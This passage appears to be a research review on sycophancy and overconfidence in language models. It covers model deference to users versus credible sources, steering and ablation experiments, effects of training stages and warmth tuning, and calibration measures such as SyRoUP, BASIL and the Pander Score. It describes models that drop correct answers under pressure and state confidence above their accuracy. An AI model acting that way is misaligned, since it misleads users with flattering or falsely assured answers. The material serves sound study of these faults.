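The source swayed the first four models far more than the user did. The gap was smaller for Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1, where the user had 85% and 75% of the source's effect, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed neither. In the other seven models, the verified-source note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without it.

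The two notes differed in wording as well as speaker. The source's note was worded "the answer is", while the user's was hedged with "I'm pretty sure the answer is". In a second test on three open models, Kumar and Chopra quoted the same claim and named the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user". The source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 points depending on the model. Hedging can't explain that gap, but the source's credentials could, since the user had none in this version.

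Ni measured the effects of confident wording and credentials separately. The test used questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening rounds, and each prompt included a note recommending a wrong option. Changing the note from "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" to "The answer is B" raised the error rate by 16 percentage points, or by 27 when a false explanation followed. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points without the explanation and about 25 with it.

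Confident wording therefore affects this model much as it affects people. The professor and the organiser were less than two points apart, so the choice of authority made little difference. A professor of the subject is the better authority on the answer, but the organiser is the more obvious person to please and should have had a clear advantage if pleasing were the main motive. These results come from one model and one family of notes, so they may not hold elsewhere.

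The note's position in the prompt also mattered. A bare claim raised the error rate most, to 21.7%, when it came just before the model answered, compared with 10.9% at the end of the system prompt. Adding a false explanation reversed the pattern. The error rate was then 67.2% when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. Moving a note from the system prompt to the start of the user's message, which keeps it before the question, changed the error rate by only a few points.

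This complicates experiments that compare sources. If one claim appears in a system prompt before the question and another in a user's message after it, a difference in their effects may come from position rather than from the speaker. Position may also help explain why a bare "I don't think that's right" can be so effective in conversation, because it is usually the last thing the model reads before replying. However, Ni tested positions only around a question the model had not yet answered.

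Kumar and Chopra also looked for a difference inside the models by comparing their internal activity with and without each kind of note. This gave one direction of change for sources and another for users. They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern. In OLMo-3.1, removing the user direction affected only agreement with users, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with both.

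Yet the source and user directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two share a large component that represents an endorsement and differ in a small one that represents who made it. Their experiments are consistent with this interpretation but did not isolate the shared component. Adding a direction derived from source notes also raised the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS gave way to a user who kept repeating a false premise, from 39% to 91%, which supports the interpretation.

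### Sycophancy as a failure of ordinary updating

A language model must be able to revise its answers in light of information in the prompt. Otherwise it could not accept a correction or use a document or search result. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) call this in-context updating. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that adopting a user's false belief is a failure of this ability rather than mainly a bid for approval. The failure occurs when a model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

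One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions they could answer correctly. Each prompt included an endorsement of a tempting wrong answer. The models followed credible sources, such as a textbook or a professor, much more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

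Users still had some special influence, as models followed "I believe the answer is..." more often than a report that a friend had chosen the same option. This might reflect a slight tendency to please the user, but it could also reflect a difference in evidence. A user who passes on a friend's opinion has not endorsed it, so it is weaker evidence than a belief the user states as their own.

To test more directly whether models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both conditions. Separate checks confirmed that the models could identify the audience and use that information when it mattered.

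This result is evidence against the idea that the model flatters users only when they will read the reply. It is less informative about where the tendency came from. If training rewarded agreement in thousands of conversations, the model may have learned to agree whenever a user states a belief, regardless of who will read the reply. Both prompts also included a statement that only factual correctness would count, which may have weakened any attempt to please.

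The strongest evidence for the updating account is that models that defer more to users also tend to defer more to sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggestion that contradicted their first answer. The suggestion was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus would look much better than Sonnet on a test that measured only deference to users, but it also rejected most of the correct suggestions.

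Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy, which warned models only about deferring to the user, also made them less willing to follow reliable sources. Across the commercial models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in willingness to follow reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and deference to sources in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also became less responsive to credible sources, including sources that were correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave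 an overlap of 70–85%, so the two mechanisms overlap substantially but are not identical.

This fits Kumar and Chopra's account of a large common component and a smaller one that depends on the speaker, but the two teams disagree on how far the behaviours can be separated. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, GPT-5.4 ignored a user who claimed expertise but often followed a verified source. If that holds for other wordings, training can remove most deference to users while leaving deference to sources largely intact. The link that Shapira and colleagues found may then reflect how developers currently reduce sycophancy more than a fixed limit on what training can do.

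Models do not overweight everything in the prompt. Gemma gave agreeing advice roughly its proper weight, and another model's earlier answer, shown without a stated accuracy, had no detectable effect. A high rate of deference to sources isn't always a fault, since it is often sensible to trust a textbook over memory. Shapira and colleagues do not calculate how much weight each claim deserved, which would require a Bayesian benchmark like Kumaran's.

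Their account is also limited to factual questions. They found no consistent sign that the same mechanism supports feedback sycophancy or excessive validation of a user's moral views. Feedback sycophancy was the only form that increased in both Anthropic training runs that Sharma and colleagues examined. Training for approval may therefore explain flattery better than why a model abandons a correct factual answer when challenged.

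## Where in training and in the network the two behaviours arise

If the same approval signal makes models both overconfident and sycophantic, both faults should grow at the training stage where developers apply it. Researchers can check this in open models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage.

### Five model families, stage by stage

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 allowed the closest look, with versions saved after instruction tuning, after direct preference optimization and at release. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the team compared only the base model with the released one. (Tülu-3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model.)

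The models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Yao and colleagues read off the probability of each option and calculated how far the model's own answer led the suggested one:

lead = log(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces this lead. Suppose a model gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 9%. Its lead is log(90/9), or 2.3, so a push of 1.5 towards Sydney leaves Canberra ahead. The same push would change the answer of a model whose lead was 1. A count of changed answers therefore depends on both how strongly a model responds to the user and how far ahead its first answer was.

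Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. In OLMo-2 the lead grew at every stage. In Tülu-3 it grew during instruction tuning and preference training, then stayed the same until release. When the suggestion came before the question, released models changed fewer answers than their base models, but only because their leads were larger; the suggestions pushed them at least as much.

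### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested responded to suggestions before any instruction tuning or preference training. They ranked the suggestions by how strongly they influenced the model and checked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim had more influence than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The direction of the difference was the same in base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

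That conclusion needs a qualification, because mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. The line "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had at least half the effect of a professor's claim. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the push beyond the effect of such a mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added between 2 and 4. The Llama 3.1 models and Tülu-3 stayed roughly level with their base model. Pretraining may have settled which speakers influence a model more, but later training increased those speakers' influence in three of the five families.

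### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into five equal groups by the size of the lead to compare models at similar levels of certainty. The base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every group. Released models dropped more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

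The next table shows how the lead and the tendency to give way changed in the two families with intermediate checkpoints.

| Stage | OLMo-2: lead | OLMo-2: giving way | Tülu-3: lead | Tülu-3: giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Rises | Unknown | Rises | Rises to its peak |
| Preference training | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls |

(The OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so there is no starting point for its tendency to give way.)

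If a common approval signal causes both behaviours, both should increase during preference training. OLMo-2 fits this prediction, but Tülu-3 does not, because both had already increased during instruction tuning, when the model imitated example replies and received no reward. Approval could still have influenced Tülu-3 indirectly if the example replies came from RLHF-trained assistants, because a model can learn to give way by copying those assistants' apologies.

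Models sometimes gave way before instruction tuning too. When the user's reply named an alternative ("I think the answer is B"), the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions, however large its original answer's lead. Released models switched on 61% to 100% of questions overall. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its most certain answers after instruction tuning, and still did so at release. Qwen2.5 was the exception among released models, giving up only about a quarter of its most certain answers.

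Other teams disagree about the stage of training at which models start giving way. According to Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that giving way grows mainly during preference training, while Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters already abandon about half their answers under a bare challenge. Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that base models hardly give way at all. These results are hard to compare, partly because a base model isn't trained to hold a conversation, so each team has to devise its own way of challenging it. A base model that repeats its earlier answer letter may only be continuing a pattern in the text. Scores from such a test are therefore a poor baseline for resistance, even if the rise in giving way after instruction tuning is real.

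### Confidence before and after the same training

Yao and colleagues measured leads rather than calibration. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured both answer probabilities and stated confidence in the same three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and their released versions. They call the released versions "instruction-tuned", but they compared only the base and released versions, so their results can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of any preference training that followed it.

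The table below shows average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model was overconfident on average. Each cell lists the base model's figure first and the released model's second.

| Model | School science | Exam questions | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31, −21 | −12, −3 | −58, −44 |
| Mistral-7B | −4, +10 | +25, +32 | −10, +23 |
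| Llama-3.1-8B | −33, +8 | −16, +23 | −24, +15 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, and in five of them it went from below the model's accuracy to above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence still fell in six of the nine, because several base models' stated confidence had been far below their accuracy. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine. Mistral's rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points on the exam questions, though its accuracy hardly changed. Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations for each question, and the released models' explanations resembled one another more than the base models' did.

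A base model's stated confidence can vary greatly between tests, as the Qwen2.5 results show. Damani and colleagues found the base model grossly overconfident, with an ECE of 53 points at 40% accuracy. In Proskurina's test, the same model's average confidence in its answers to everyday reasoning questions was 27%, but it got 85% right. The tests used different questions and different methods. Damani's team had the model write its answer and confidence together, whereas Proskurina's took the most probable option as the answer and then asked for a probability in a separate prompt. Given this gap, it is unsafe to say how confident a base model is, or that overconfidence begins at one particular stage.

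Yao and Proskurina used the same three pairs, but whether the models that gained the most confidence also became the most sycophantic depends on how confidence is measured. Qwen2.5 gained only 9 to 12 points in stated confidence and was the most resistant to a named alternative, while Llama 3.1 gained 41 to 44 points and gave way on nearly everything, which suggests a common cause. However, Llama's answer probabilities sharpened the least of the three on every dataset, so the pattern reverses if confidence means probabilities. Three models would be too few to settle the question even if the two measures agreed.

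Neither team counted hedges or strengtheners. The evidence on which training stage changes wording still comes from Zhou and colleagues' 2024 comparison, in which the GPT-3 family switched from hedges to strengtheners with RLHF. Training for approval may therefore affect phrasing more than the probabilities behind it, though the models and tests are too different to compare directly.

### Could curing overconfidence make models give way more?

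The more strongly a model favours one answer over another, the harder it is for pressure to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. This awkwardly links overconfidence and sycophancy. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined the effect of pressure in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and some prompts added pressure towards the wrong one. Pooled over all models, an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer overturned 55% of correct answers. A user who was "very sure" overturned 47%, and one who was "very unsure" overturned 17%. Prompts that described the user or mentioned a reward, without endorsing an answer, overturned fewer than 1%.

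On questions that both versions of a model had right, the base models changed 23.3% of their answers under pressure and the released models 16.3%. The right answer's median lead, measured in log-odds, was 10.75 larger in the released models, which multiplies the odds by about 47,000. Pressure also moved the released models further, by a median of 2.67. Much of this is a change of scale, as the released models' leads varied 3.9 times as much from question to question. If training only multiplied every log-odds by 3.9, the released models would give the same answers as the base models, with or without pressure. After adjusting for scale, De Marez and colleagues still found a clearly larger lead in the released models but detected no difference in sensitivity to pressure.

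Released models with more than 7 billion parameters were nearly always harder to sway than their base models, while smaller ones were sometimes much easier to sway. Yao's checkpoints are at this boundary, so their pattern may not hold for much smaller or larger models. De Marez and colleagues also applied all their pressure before the model had answered, and Yao found fewer changed answers after training in that situation. Neither result shows that released models give way less in conversation.

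De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model out of its overconfidence might shrink the lead that protects its correct answers. Suppose a model is 99% sure of one of two answers, a lead of 4.6 in log-odds. An objection that reduces the lead by 3 leaves it 83% sure, so it keeps its answer. If calibration training had first lowered its confidence to 80%, a lead of 1.4, the same objection would lower its confidence to 17%, so reducing its overconfidence would have made it more sycophantic.

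De Marez and colleagues did not test whether reducing overconfidence makes a model give way more often, and not every remedy would have that effect. Rescaling a model's probabilities afterwards shrinks both the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives and the effect of pressure on that lead, so the preferred answer stays the same. Training only the stated confidence number, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did with answers held fixed, need not change the lead. De Marez and colleagues cite Leng's repairs as an example of the risk, but Leng's results concern confidence ratings, which can change without the answer probabilities changing. The risk is greatest for training that flattens the probabilities themselves and leaves the model just as responsive to pressure. Anyone who tries such training should measure how often the model gives way before and after.

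### Agreement and praise inside the network

Researchers also get a different kind of evidence from the activity inside a finished model. As the model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compute the average difference between the activations for answers that show a behaviour and those for answers that do not. This difference is called a direction. In activation steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and see which behaviours change.

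Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used steering to test whether sycophancy is a single mechanism. They built prompts from simple arithmetic and facts, with a user who says, for example, that 18 − 12 is 5. They looked for one direction for agreeing with a false claim, one for agreeing with a true claim, and one for praising the user ("You are brilliant"). They used only questions that the model answered correctly when no one offered an opinion, so that ignorance would not explain its agreement with false claims.

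In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but almost unrelated by layer 25, where it was 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Steering was also selective. Averaged over layers, the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points and no other behaviour by more than 1.0. The praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points and the other behaviours by at most 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where changing praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

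The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger than the evidence that true agreement is separate from false agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering towards any kind of agreement could increase only false agreement, and steering away from it could reduce only true agreement. The main experiment would therefore look selective even if a single "agree" direction controlled both. The praise result does not have this problem, because steering towards praise could have increased false agreement and did not.

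A harder test, on questions about common misconceptions, left more room for change, as the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers. Steering along the false-agreement direction changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour. The corresponding ratio for the true-agreement direction was 2.9. The evidence from longer conversations is weaker. Steering towards false agreement made the model yield 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 for the true-agreement direction, but the two had similar effects on how often the model changed its position.

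One reward could have strengthened both praise and agreement while the network stored them apart, so their separate directions don't imply separate causes. Vennemeyer and colleagues do show that removing flattery from a model need not stop it from endorsing mistakes. Their result also gives a reason to expect that confident wording could have its own direction, since it resembles agreement even less than praise does.

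### Assertiveness inside the network

In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters to predict people's ratings of how assertive 645 texts were. The texts included online comments and persuasive arguments. In the middle layers, the activations for the 25 most assertive texts formed two clusters. The researchers used ChatGPT's summaries of the texts to label one cluster emotional and the other, whose texts relied on evidence and statistics, logical.

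They then removed one cluster's direction at a time. Removing the emotional direction made the model's ratings worse for many texts, including unassertive ones, while removing the logical direction did so mainly for assertive texts that argued from evidence. This suggests that a model can represent forcefulness and the appearance of evidence separately. The distinction matters for Wen's reading task, where the misleading arguments convinced evaluators through invented statistics rather than strengtheners.

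The study is small, with one small model and two clusters based on 25 texts. It also examined how the model recognises assertiveness in other people's writing. Tsujimura and Tagade did not steer the model to write more assertively. Phrases of certainty, which partly overlapped with the logical cluster, had little influence on the model's ratings.

Neither Vennemeyer's team nor Tsujimura and Tagade measured the overlap between an assertiveness direction and a sycophancy direction. Doing so would require extracting both directions from the same model, using minimal pairs. The pairs for assertiveness could be replies that name Canberra with and without a hedge, and those for sycophancy could be replies that agree and disagree with the user at the same level of certainty. A similarity score would not be enough, because Kumar and Chopra found that directions for users and for other sources were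 nearly parallel yet had partly separate effects. A more informative test would be to steer the model towards assured wording and count how often it endorses a user's mistake, then steer it towards agreement and count its hedges.

### Training a warm manner

An experiment on warmth comes closer to showing whether training a model to adopt a manner can change what it agrees with. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 assistant replies from real conversations to be warmer, without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This stage was supervised fine-tuning, so it used no reward for approval or agreement.

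They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate, on average, for each kind of personal material in the prompt.

| Added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
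| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages are below the abstract's range of "+10 to +30 percentage points" or near the bottom of it. The 11-point figure overstates the effect on sycophancy, because the warm models made 7.4 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so most of the increase was a more general loss of accuracy. The remaining four points or so are a better estimate of how much warmth training increased the models' deference to a user's stated mistake.

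Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether warmth was responsible:

- On benchmarks of general knowledge and school maths, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from an 8.6-point fall in general knowledge for the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length lowered the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
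- Three of the models also received training on the same conversations in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the loss.
- Asking three of the original models for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The cold models are this study's closest test of assured wording. A direct, neutral reply reads much like a confident plain statement, and training models to write that way did not consistently make them less accurate or more agreeable. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure how confident the replies sounded, and the cold style may have differed from the warm one in several respects.

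Warmth is also linked to agreement in a way that confidence is not. The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, to reassure and encourage, and to write as if to a trusted friend. Some definitions of sycophancy include validation, and someone who has just comforted a sad user may find it awkward to contradict them. Warmth and agreement probably occur together in human writing often enough for a model to learn the association. An expert's confident tone accompanies contradiction ("No, it's Canberra") at least as naturally as agreement.

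A warm reply can be confident ("I'm so sorry, but it's definitely Canberra") or tentative ("I hear you, and I think it may be Canberra"). The experiment therefore shows that training only a model's manner can change what it agrees with, but not that training it to sound confident would have the same effect. All five models had already had at least instruction tuning, so it is also unclear whether they learned to associate warmth with agreement from human text or from earlier training on people's preferences. Repeating the procedure on base models would help to separate these two sources. Rewriting the same 3,667 replies to be more confident or more tentative, instead of warmer or colder, would test the effect of confidence directly.

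## Measuring confidence and agreement in the same test

Most of the experiments on overconfidence and sycophancy measured only one of them, each with its own models and questions. Measuring both in the same answers can show how much of a model's overconfidence appears only when a user expresses an opinion. Two research teams with some members in common have developed methods that come close to this, one for questions with known answers and one for judgements under uncertainty.

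### How a user's suggestion affects confidence estimates

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested open models with and without a suggested answer from the user. The models answered 3,900 exam and reasoning questions and forecast how 800 unfinished conversations would end, for example whether a negotiation would produce a deal. The table shows how much the suggestions changed accuracy, in percentage points.

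| Task and model | All suggestions wrong | All suggestions right |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, Llama 3.1 8B | −45.4 | +31.2 |
| Forecasts, Mistral 7B | −39.2 | +41.8 |
| Forecasts, Mixtral 8x22B | −38.5 | +28.9 |
| Forecasts, Qwen2 72B | −21.0 | +18.0 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | −16.4 | +19.9 |
| Questions, Mixtral 8x22B | −6.8 | +30.1 |
| Questions, Gemma 2 9B | −19.7 | +30.2 |

Sicilia and colleagues then checked whether the models' confidence still predicted which answers were right. They used either the model's own rating from 1 to 10 or the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Neither is a reliable probability of being right, so they converted them with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to a small set of answers already marked right or wrong:

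log-odds of being right = a × confidence signal + b

They scored the resulting estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. For forecasts, the score improved by 7 to 10 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) when every suggestion was wrong and by 12 to 13 points when every suggestion was right. It seems odd that misleading a model would make its errors easier to predict.

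At least part of the improvement could come from the drop in accuracy alone. If a model is right half the time, estimating 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 25 points. If wrong suggestions cut its accuracy to 10%, estimating 10% for every answer gives a better score of 9, although the estimates still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the curve for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, so the estimates could adjust to the new accuracy. When a quarter or three-quarters of the suggestions were right, the improvement was only 1.5 to 3.7 points. A developer who doesn't know how often users are right could not refit the curve so precisely.

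Their correction, SyRoUP (Sycophancy-Robust Uncertainty Estimation through Platt Scaling), lets the curve depend on what the user did:

log-odds of being right = a × signal + b + shift + slope change × signal

The shift and the slope change differ across four cases: no suggestion, a suggestion without a stated confidence, one from a user who is "about 20% sure" and one from a user who is "about 80% sure". Suppose a model rates its confidence at 8 out of 10, and such answers are right 70% of the time when the user suggests nothing and 50% of the time when an unsure user suggests something. If both cases are equally common, ordinary Platt scaling gives 60% for both, while SyRoUP can give 70% and 50%.

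Sicilia and colleagues report the share of the variation in correctness that each estimate explains, which removes the effect of overall accuracy. For forecasts based on word probabilities, SyRoUP raised this share from −0.6% to 5.0% when users were calibrated, meaning that those who said "20% sure" were right 20% of the time. The share was only 0.2% when users' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. On the exam and reasoning questions, SyRoUP explained 13.1% of the variation when every suggestion was right, compared with 2.0% for ordinary Platt scaling.

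SyRoUP changes the confidence estimate but not the answer, so the model defers as much as before. Its four cases also don't record whether the answer matches the user's suggestion, so an answer that adopts an unsure user's idea gets the same adjustment as one that rejects it. That difference matters most for detecting sycophancy.

People who see only the finished answer are unlikely to notice that the model deferred to the user. Sicilia and colleagues asked annotators how likely Qwen2's explanations were to change their minds, without revealing that half of the explanations followed a wrong suggestion. The ratings for the two halves did not differ significantly. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned relying on a user's suggestion. Detecting sycophancy therefore requires comparing answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion.

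### Comparing a model's update with Bayes' rule

Such a comparison can still count sensible behaviour as sycophancy, because a user's opinion may be evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) try to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability that the model should give once it has the evidence. Because the method checks whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, it also works for moral questions with no agreed answer.

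Here is a hypothetical update. A model reads part of a negotiation and gives a 40% chance of a deal. It then learns that the buyer has raised their offer. It considers this 60% likely if a deal is coming and 30% likely if not. The consistent new probability is:

0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.42 = 57%

Atwell and colleagues ask for the updated probability under three conditions. In this example, the model might reply as follows.

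| Opinion in the prompt | Stated chance of a deal | Distance from 57% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 5 points |
| "Emma believes there will be a deal" | 66% | 9 points |
| "I believe there will be a deal" | 78% | 21 points |

Emma's opinion adds 0.17 to the log-odds, and replacing Emma with the user adds another 0.60. The extra 0.60 is the measure of sycophancy because it excludes the effect of information that anyone's opinion might carry. This assumes that the user knows no more than Emma. A user who took part in the negotiation might know much more, and then some of the extra shift would be reasonable.

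The next table gives the average shifts for six models when Atwell and colleagues asked them directly for the probability. The tasks were forecasting conversations, making moral judgements and judging what is acceptable in different cultures.

| Model | Adding another person's opinion | Replacing that person with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
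| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

Attributing the opinion to the user rather than a third party had a significant extra effect on every model, but the size varied greatly. A shift of 1.16 in log-odds would move a probability from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.08 would move it to 52%. GPT-4o mini responded mainly to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it. Without the third-party condition, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

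These models updated poorly even when the prompt didn't include the user's opinion. Their typical error (root mean square) relative to Bayes' rule was already between 20 and 45 points, and adding the opinion changed it by only −3 to +6 points.

Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already updated too far and usually reduced it when the model had not updated far enough. The increase follows from how they selected the cases. If a model is already above the Bayesian answer and the user's opinion pushes it higher, its error must grow. The reduction is more informative, because it shows that sycophancy can go undetected in a test that checks only whether the final probability is reasonable. If the model in the example had said 45% before anyone gave an opinion, the same total push would have taken it to 64% and cut its error from 12 points to 7.

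The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B to make more consistent updates, one version by imitation and another by direct preference optimization. Both versions came closer to Bayes' rule. Imitation reduced the user's extra effect from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of another person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so much of the improvement came from treating other people more like the user. After imitation training, the total shift fell from 1.16 to 0.78 when the researchers asked once, but rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when they averaged five samples. The preference-trained version had a smaller total shift on both measures.

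### Expressed support and the user's phrasing

Both methods use numerical confidence, but users usually see only words. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, estimate how strongly ordinary sentences support a claim. Two language models act as judges and read each text as if its writer were placing a bet on the claim. They rate the user's prompt and the assistant's reply separately, and Botas and colleagues fit a line for each claim:

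log-odds in the reply = intercept + slope × log-odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. At a score of 20, a user who sounds 90% sure instead of undecided would move a neutral reply from 50% to about 61%. The score captures partial deference, such as replying "it might still work out" to a user with a hopeless plan, which a count of changed answers would miss.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models on 349 claims. In conversation, current flagship models scored between 1 (Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero) and 28 (GLM-5.2), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 16. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a health notice with an exaggerated figure. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70.

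The slope measures deference, while overconfidence affects the intercept, so a model that expresses 99% certainty about every claim, whatever the user thinks, has a Pander Score of zero. To detect its overconfidence, an experimenter would have to compare the support it expresses with how often the claims are true.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, vary the user's phrasing more systematically and need no judge. The model must reply with a single token, such as A or B, after a nudge towards A or away from it:

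score = log₁₀(share choosing A after "It's certainly A" / share choosing A after "It's certainly not A")

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the score is 0.6. Across six models and three sets of moral, preference and debate questions, scores were mostly positive and generally rose with the user's certainty. On debate questions, though, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to go against users who sounded certain (a score of −0.35). SWAY measures only which answer the model chooses, so it can't show whether the model would have hedged.

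The score is also unstable when one share is close to zero. To avoid division by zero, the formula adds 0.000001 to each share. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition, which is possible only if it never chose A after the negative nudge. If it had chosen A once in 500 questions, the score would have been about 2.7.

### One complete test, with hypothetical numbers

The following test is an illustration with hypothetical results. An experimenter takes 1,000 questions with known answers and picks a tempting wrong answer for each, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. The model answers each question in three versions, one with no opinion from the user, one where the user suggests the right answer ("I think it's Canberra") and one where the user suggests the wrong one ("I think it's Sydney").

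For each answer, the experimenter records whether it is right, whether it matches the wrong suggestion and which epistemic markers it contains. To get the stated confidence, they copy the conversation after the answer and ask for a probability in the copy, because asking beforehand might change the answer. They also sample 20 answers to each version and record the share that match the most common one.

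| | No opinion | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 86% | 50% |
| Answers naming the tempting wrong option | 20% | 9% | 45% |
| Average stated confidence | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 15 points | 4 points | 38 points |
| Answers with a hedge | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Share of samples giving the most common answer | 82% | 91% | 66% |

When the user backs a wrong answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 15 points to 38. The 23 extra points have two parts:

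increase in gap = lost accuracy + added confidence = (70 − 50) + (88 − 85) = 20 + 3

Nearly all the increase comes from the model adopting wrong answers while remaining as confident as before. Sycophancy can't explain the original 15 points, since nobody had expressed an opinion. An experimenter who tested only the third version would report 38 points of overconfidence and might attribute all of it to sycophancy.

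The second row prevents a similar mistake about agreement. The model gives the user's wrong answer 45% of the time, but it would give that answer 20% of the time without seeing the user's opinion, so the opinion accounts for only 25 percentage points.

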